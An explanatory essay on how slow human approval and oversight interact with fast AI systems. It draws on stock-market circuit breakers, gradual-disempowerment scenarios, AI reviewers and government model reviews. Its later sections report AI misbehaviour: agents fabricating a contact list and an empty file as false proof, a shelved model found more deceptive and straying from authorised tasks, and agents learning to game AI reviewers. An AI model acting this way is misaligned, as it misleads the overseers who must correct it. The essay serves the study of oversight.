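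These rules are partly censorship, since the government wants to control what chatbots say about politics, so they are weak evidence that China would slow down for safety. But they show that a government in a technological race will make its own companies wait for something it values enough. They also show how a government can shorten a check without removing it.

### Limits that AI companies might agree on

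AI companies describe their position in much the same terms as the game. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published proposals for regulating the most advanced AI (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

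Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for pacing AI, but did not ask for a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to The Decoder, they wanted the ability to brake if necessary and warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

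Statements like these commit a company to little as long as no joint limit exists, because it can call for one and keep racing. Large companies may also expect to cope with regulation better than their smaller competitors. But the statements suggest that several of the competing companies would prefer that everyone wait.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This would amount to a new approval loop, in which AI models rather than factories would need approval.

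Such an agreement needs a common measure of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity. Companies could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor its behaviour well enough.

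Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's figures. He acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In the game, keeping approval is much easier when each side can see what the other is doing, so publishing the data is useful even if nobody adopts the limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called the measure an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

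One weakness is that a company at the agreed limit could keep making its models more capable without changing their official score. Companies train models in two stages. A model first learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does this. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and Kaplan notes that perplexity doesn't depend on this second stage. The company could therefore leave the first stage alone and put its extra computing power into the second.

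Enforcement would be just as hard. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would apply the limits to itself, and the companies also supply the published figures. A rival couldn't be sure whether a secret model had exceeded the limits. A deal between OpenAI and Anthropic also wouldn't bind Google, Meta or Chinese developers, any of which could take customers from companies that waited. Outside inspectors and penalties would help with both problems, but the companies would need governments to provide them.

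## What does slow human oversight mean for the control of advanced AI?

A limit on how capable AI models may become would apply before anyone used a new model. People also have to correct the AI systems that are already running, where delay does a different kind of harm. Approval latency reduces output by holding up decisions that may well be good. Oversight latency is the time between an AI system's mistake and a human correction taking effect, and its harm is the damage the system does during that time.

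Dropping an approval loop removes the wait for approval but makes the time taken to correct problems matter more, because people then have to notice a problem, find its cause, choose a remedy and carry it out while the factory keeps running.

### How far a mistake spreads before anyone stops it

For a system that works at a steady pace, the arithmetic is simple:

*actions before a correction* = *actions per hour* × *hours until the correction takes effect*

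An AI system that adjusts valves 1,000 times an hour based on a false assumption will make 8,000 bad adjustments if an operator takes eight hours to correct it. If the system works ten times faster, the operator has to correct it within 48 minutes to keep the total the same.

Production speeds up as factories build more factories. If every new machine inherits the same flaw, the number of flawed machines grows until someone corrects the flaw.

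| Delay before the correction | Growth at 0.71 a year | Growth at 1.5 a year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| One month | 1.06 times | 1.13 times | 2 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 64 times |

The first two rates come from Binder's estimates for an automated economy. At a rate of 0.71, a thousand flawed robots become about 1,400 in six months, which is bad but manageable. If they double every month, they become 64,000. Nothing in Binder's calculations grows that fast, and physical machines would do so only in the speculative nanotechnology stage. AI software is different because anyone with enough computers can copy it in minutes.

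The amount of flawed work grows too. If the number of machines doubles every month, they do as much work in six months as the original machines would have done in 91. At a growth rate of 0.71 a year, they do about seven months' worth.

How serious a mistake is depends on whether it can be undone, not just on how fast it happens. A payroll system might pay 10,000 people the wrong amount in one second, and the company could correct most of the payments the next day. A robot crew might take a week to drill through the clay that protects a town's groundwater, but a quick correction won't help once the water is polluted.

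Some mistakes also become harder to undo with time. Fresh concrete is easier to remove than a finished foundation, and a new power plant is easier to close than one a city has come to depend on.

### What stock exchanges learned from two accidents

Computers have traded shares faster than people can follow for many years, so stock markets offer real evidence about oversight latency.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program was selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. It based its selling rate on trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs were rapidly buying and reselling the same contracts, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At the worst point of this "flash crash", the Dow Jones index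 was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago exchange that runs the futures market paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to rise. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group had an interest in praising its own mechanism, but the timing supports its account, because prices began to recover before the fund's program stopped selling at 2:51.

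The five-second pause was too short for anyone to think through a market crisis. It mainly interrupted programs that were reacting to each other. Human judgement came in over the following minutes, as trading firms whose systems had shut down decided whether to restart them.

Individual shares had a second crisis at about the same time, and some briefly sold for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading while other markets carried on. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* reports that this diverted orders to the other markets and greatly increased the pressure on them. Regulators therefore made later pauses apply everywhere at once. Under rules from June 2010, a share that moved 10% within five minutes stopped trading for five minutes on every American exchange, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

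Longer pauses, known as circuit breakers, give people time to think. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they halted the whole American stock market four times for 15 minutes each, according to the exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021). *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that people also traded more and bought the shares that had fallen furthest. It concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Four halts in ten days is a small sample, but the finding fits what happened in 2010.

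#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital had no such brake on one of its systems. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in a 2013 settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight was installing new trading software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The program originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the program. On 1 August 2012 the server that had been missed began using the old program again, and the program kept sending orders after the original ones had been filled.

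In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed the messages as alarms. Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as the market opened. Most of the delay came after that, while technicians looked for the cause without disconnecting the system from the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well.

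Knight's unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but passing the limit didn't stop the trading. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace it passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at that point would probably have kept the loss well below $1 million, and the technicians could then have taken all day to find the fault.

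Staff should be able to stop a fast system before they understand what is wrong with it. Hurried people also make worse decisions. Forethought imagines the Cuban missile crisis running ten times faster. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

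#### Why factories are harder to pause

An exchange can halt all its trading at once because every order passes through its computers. Robot factories, however, would belong to many companies in many countries. If one country paused production, buyers might order from another, much as traders turned to other markets when New York stopped trading. The SEC could fix that problem because it regulated all the American exchanges, but no regulator has authority over all the world's factories.

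An exchange also has an obvious danger signal, such as a price falling 10% in five minutes. No single number shows that a thousand factories are going wrong. Sensors could trigger a pause if power use or emissions rose too quickly, but a weak weld might not affect any reading until it broke.

Stopping a factory can itself cause harm. Pausing a market mostly inconveniences investors, but a wastewater plant that stops may release sewage, and a furnace that cools too fast may crack. Engineers would have to design each plant to stop safely. It would often be better to let existing factories run and block only new copies of a suspect design.

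The last difference is that exchanges can cancel trades, whereas nobody can undo the filling of a wetland. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Factories take time to build, which gives people time to intervene. If robot crews need half a year for a large structure, as Binder thinks, an inspector visiting weekly would have about 25 chances to stop a bad project before it opened, whereas Knight's staff had 45 minutes to act.

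### When no single action is the mistake

A circuit breaker needs something to trigger it, and some researchers worry about a loss of control that might not do so, because every step looks sensible and nobody can point to the action that went wrong.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells such a story about what he calls the "production web". Critch had once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, and speed matters a great deal in his account:

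1. Companies adopt AI software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that companies without it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade mostly with each other, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this web of companies needs nothing from outside it.
3. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records that would have shown what the companies are doing.
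4. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show a court that anyone has suffered harm. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people.
5. When people finally agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

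Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the strict ones give in. The ending stays the same because in each version competition rewards whoever removes the slowest human step. Critch later explained to sceptical readers that a board might start with regular meetings to check on an AI chief executive that always follows its instructions, then drop the meetings because rivals decide faster.

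*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't neglect them completely. In the United States, for example, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century.

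A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, much as some oil-rich states do today. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put companies at a serious disadvantage. They also doubt that close oversight would work, because AI labour would be too fast, extensive and complex for people to follow.

They also doubt that one institution could make up for another's failure. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then rely on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their work, so they would have less power to hold it to account.

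Slow human oversight can cause problems even if no AI system is trying to seize power. These problems could last for years, because each decision to remove a human might save money and do no visible harm.

#### What critics say

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes labeled very rough, raises several objections. The first is that if machines do all the work, all income goes to the machines' owners, who by default are people. Wealth might end up with very few of them, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

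A rough calculation supports part of this objection. Suppose an automated company spends 5% of its income on people's needs while its rivals reinvest everything and grow at a rate of 0.71 a year. After 13 years the rivals have grown about 10,000-fold, and the company is still 63% as large as they are, so looking after people would be fairly cheap. If the company instead reinvests everything but all its new capital stands idle for six months awaiting human approval, it is only about 11% as large as its rivals after the same 13 years. Competition would therefore put much more pressure on companies to drop slow human approval than to stop spending on people's needs.

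A second objection is that the worst outcome requires AI systems that don't do what their owners want. Honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the main countries and AI companies that they were losing control, and a small group of leaders could agree to stop. The guess in the notes is that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI. The best reply to this objection, also in the notes, is that people might come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks.

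Handing decisions to AI might not be bad, according to the notes. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a trustworthy AI system might make better decisions for them. If so, a human approver would add little but delay. But people need time to find out whether the system is trustworthy, and competition pushes them to hand over decisions before they know.

Finally, gradual problems should leave time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios show societies drifting towards disaster without serious opposition, even though people have often organised to resist new technologies or change their course. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause great social conflict before the AI arrives. This year's local votes against data centres suggest that he is right to expect resistance.

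It is less clear whether people would resist in time, since an automated economy could grow about fivefold during a review as long as Micron's. Even a change gradual enough for everyone to see can happen faster than a legislature can respond. People would also have to start resisting before they relied on the new system for food and power, because after that, shutting it down could hurt them more than the system did.

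### Can AI do the checking?

If people are too slow to check what AI systems do, other AI systems might be fast enough. One reason to use them is that human review copes badly with volume. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August study for the Australian government, calls this problem "oversight saturation". AI agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than their overseers can follow, and the overseers get tired or trust the agents too much. Saturation can go unnoticed for a long time because most of the unchecked actions are fine.

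Reid and colleagues propose several remedies:

- An organisation sets a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation slows the agents, pauses the least important ones or adds reviewers.
- Managers plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch.
- Reviewers have the power to stop an agent and reverse its actions, as well as to refuse approval.
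- People keep making some of the decisions themselves, so that they don't lose the skill.

These recommendations have not been tested, but planting errors takes little effort and would let an office measure how much its reviewers miss. Slowing the agents would also work, but it would bring back the approval delays that companies wanted to avoid.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that official rules often direct overseers to understand a system's limits and interpret its output, but contain little about whether a person can realistically do this at every decision.

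Many organisations avoid saturation by giving their AI systems little freedom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. That limit would not work for a factory network that took thousands of steps an hour. The same paper describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

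Choosing AI systems that are easier to review would also help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another study in which two systems, working on their own, were within 0.3 percentage points of each other in accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. A company that compared only accuracy would miss a large difference in how many reviewers each system needs.

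An AI reviewer can read every action without getting tired, and a company can run more copies of it as the workload grows, which isn't possible with human reviewers. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the AI classifier also caught far more of the dangerous ones than people did. For decisions that take milliseconds, the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer is probably a fixed rule or no review at all.

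#### When the checker makes the same mistake

Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that AI reviewers may share blind spots with the systems they check. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of errors. Only 1% of errors get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 10% still do if they always miss the same ones. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3% get through, and adding ten more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring that below 5%.

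Real models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many models on test questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Both studies used older models than today's, but if the trend has continued, shared blind spots will have become more common as models improved.

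Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

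Using models from different companies didn't prevent that mistake. But none of the agents was assigned to check the others' claims, so the case is better evidence of how errors spread than of how well a dedicated reviewer would work. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each file and on what evidence, which would have exposed the empty file.

An AI reviewer can also become less reliable if a company trains its AI agents to score well with it, because the agents may learn to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses instead of doing better work. The reviewer would then report fewer problems while the real number stayed the same or grew.

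Factories can partly avoid this problem because simulations and physical limits on machines provide fast checks that don't need a language model. These checks can also fail, but probably for different reasons than an AI designer would. People could then focus on cases where the checks disagree, and on planting errors to see which ones the AI reviewers miss.

### Does a month of review fit the pace of AI?

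A single AI model might run thousands of factories, so approving the model is like approving a standard factory design, where one missed flaw affects every copy.

The United States has moved some way towards such reviews. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licence, but companies may not feel free to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

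Outsiders can't easily judge how good the government's reviews are. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The withdrawal shows that a government can sometimes correct a release quickly. It was possible because Anthropic controlled access to the models. No order can recall every copy of a model that people have been able to download, so review before release matters much more for those models.

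Companies also refuse approval to their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers seem to have waited only about a month longer for a new model. The case also shows that testers can find serious problems before release, but not how many they miss.

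A 30-day review is still short enough to be useful at the current pace. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the total research effort of AI systems would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched that of human researchers. At that rate, it would grow by about 30% during a 30-day review, so a newly approved model would be slightly out of date. It would almost triple during a four-month review, which would give companies a much stronger reason to avoid the review.

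The number of reviews could become a bigger problem than their length. If ten companies each released a model every two months and each review took 30 days, about five models would be under review at any time. With weekly releases, there would be more than 40.

A month is enough to test whether a model can break into computer networks or whether it lies to its testers, but not to see how its factory designs hold up over several years. For that, regulators would need a limited first release, reports of failures and the power to withdraw the model later.

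Pre-release review also does not cover what a model does inside the company that built it. A developer can use an unreleased model to write code and help design its successor. The 30-day wait then does little to slow development, because work on the next model continues during it, but the model may have done months of unreviewed work by the time the government sees it.

Moving the review to before internal use would close that gap but slow development more. If a company needed each new model to help build the next one, and building took two months, a one-month review of each model would cut output from six models a year to four.
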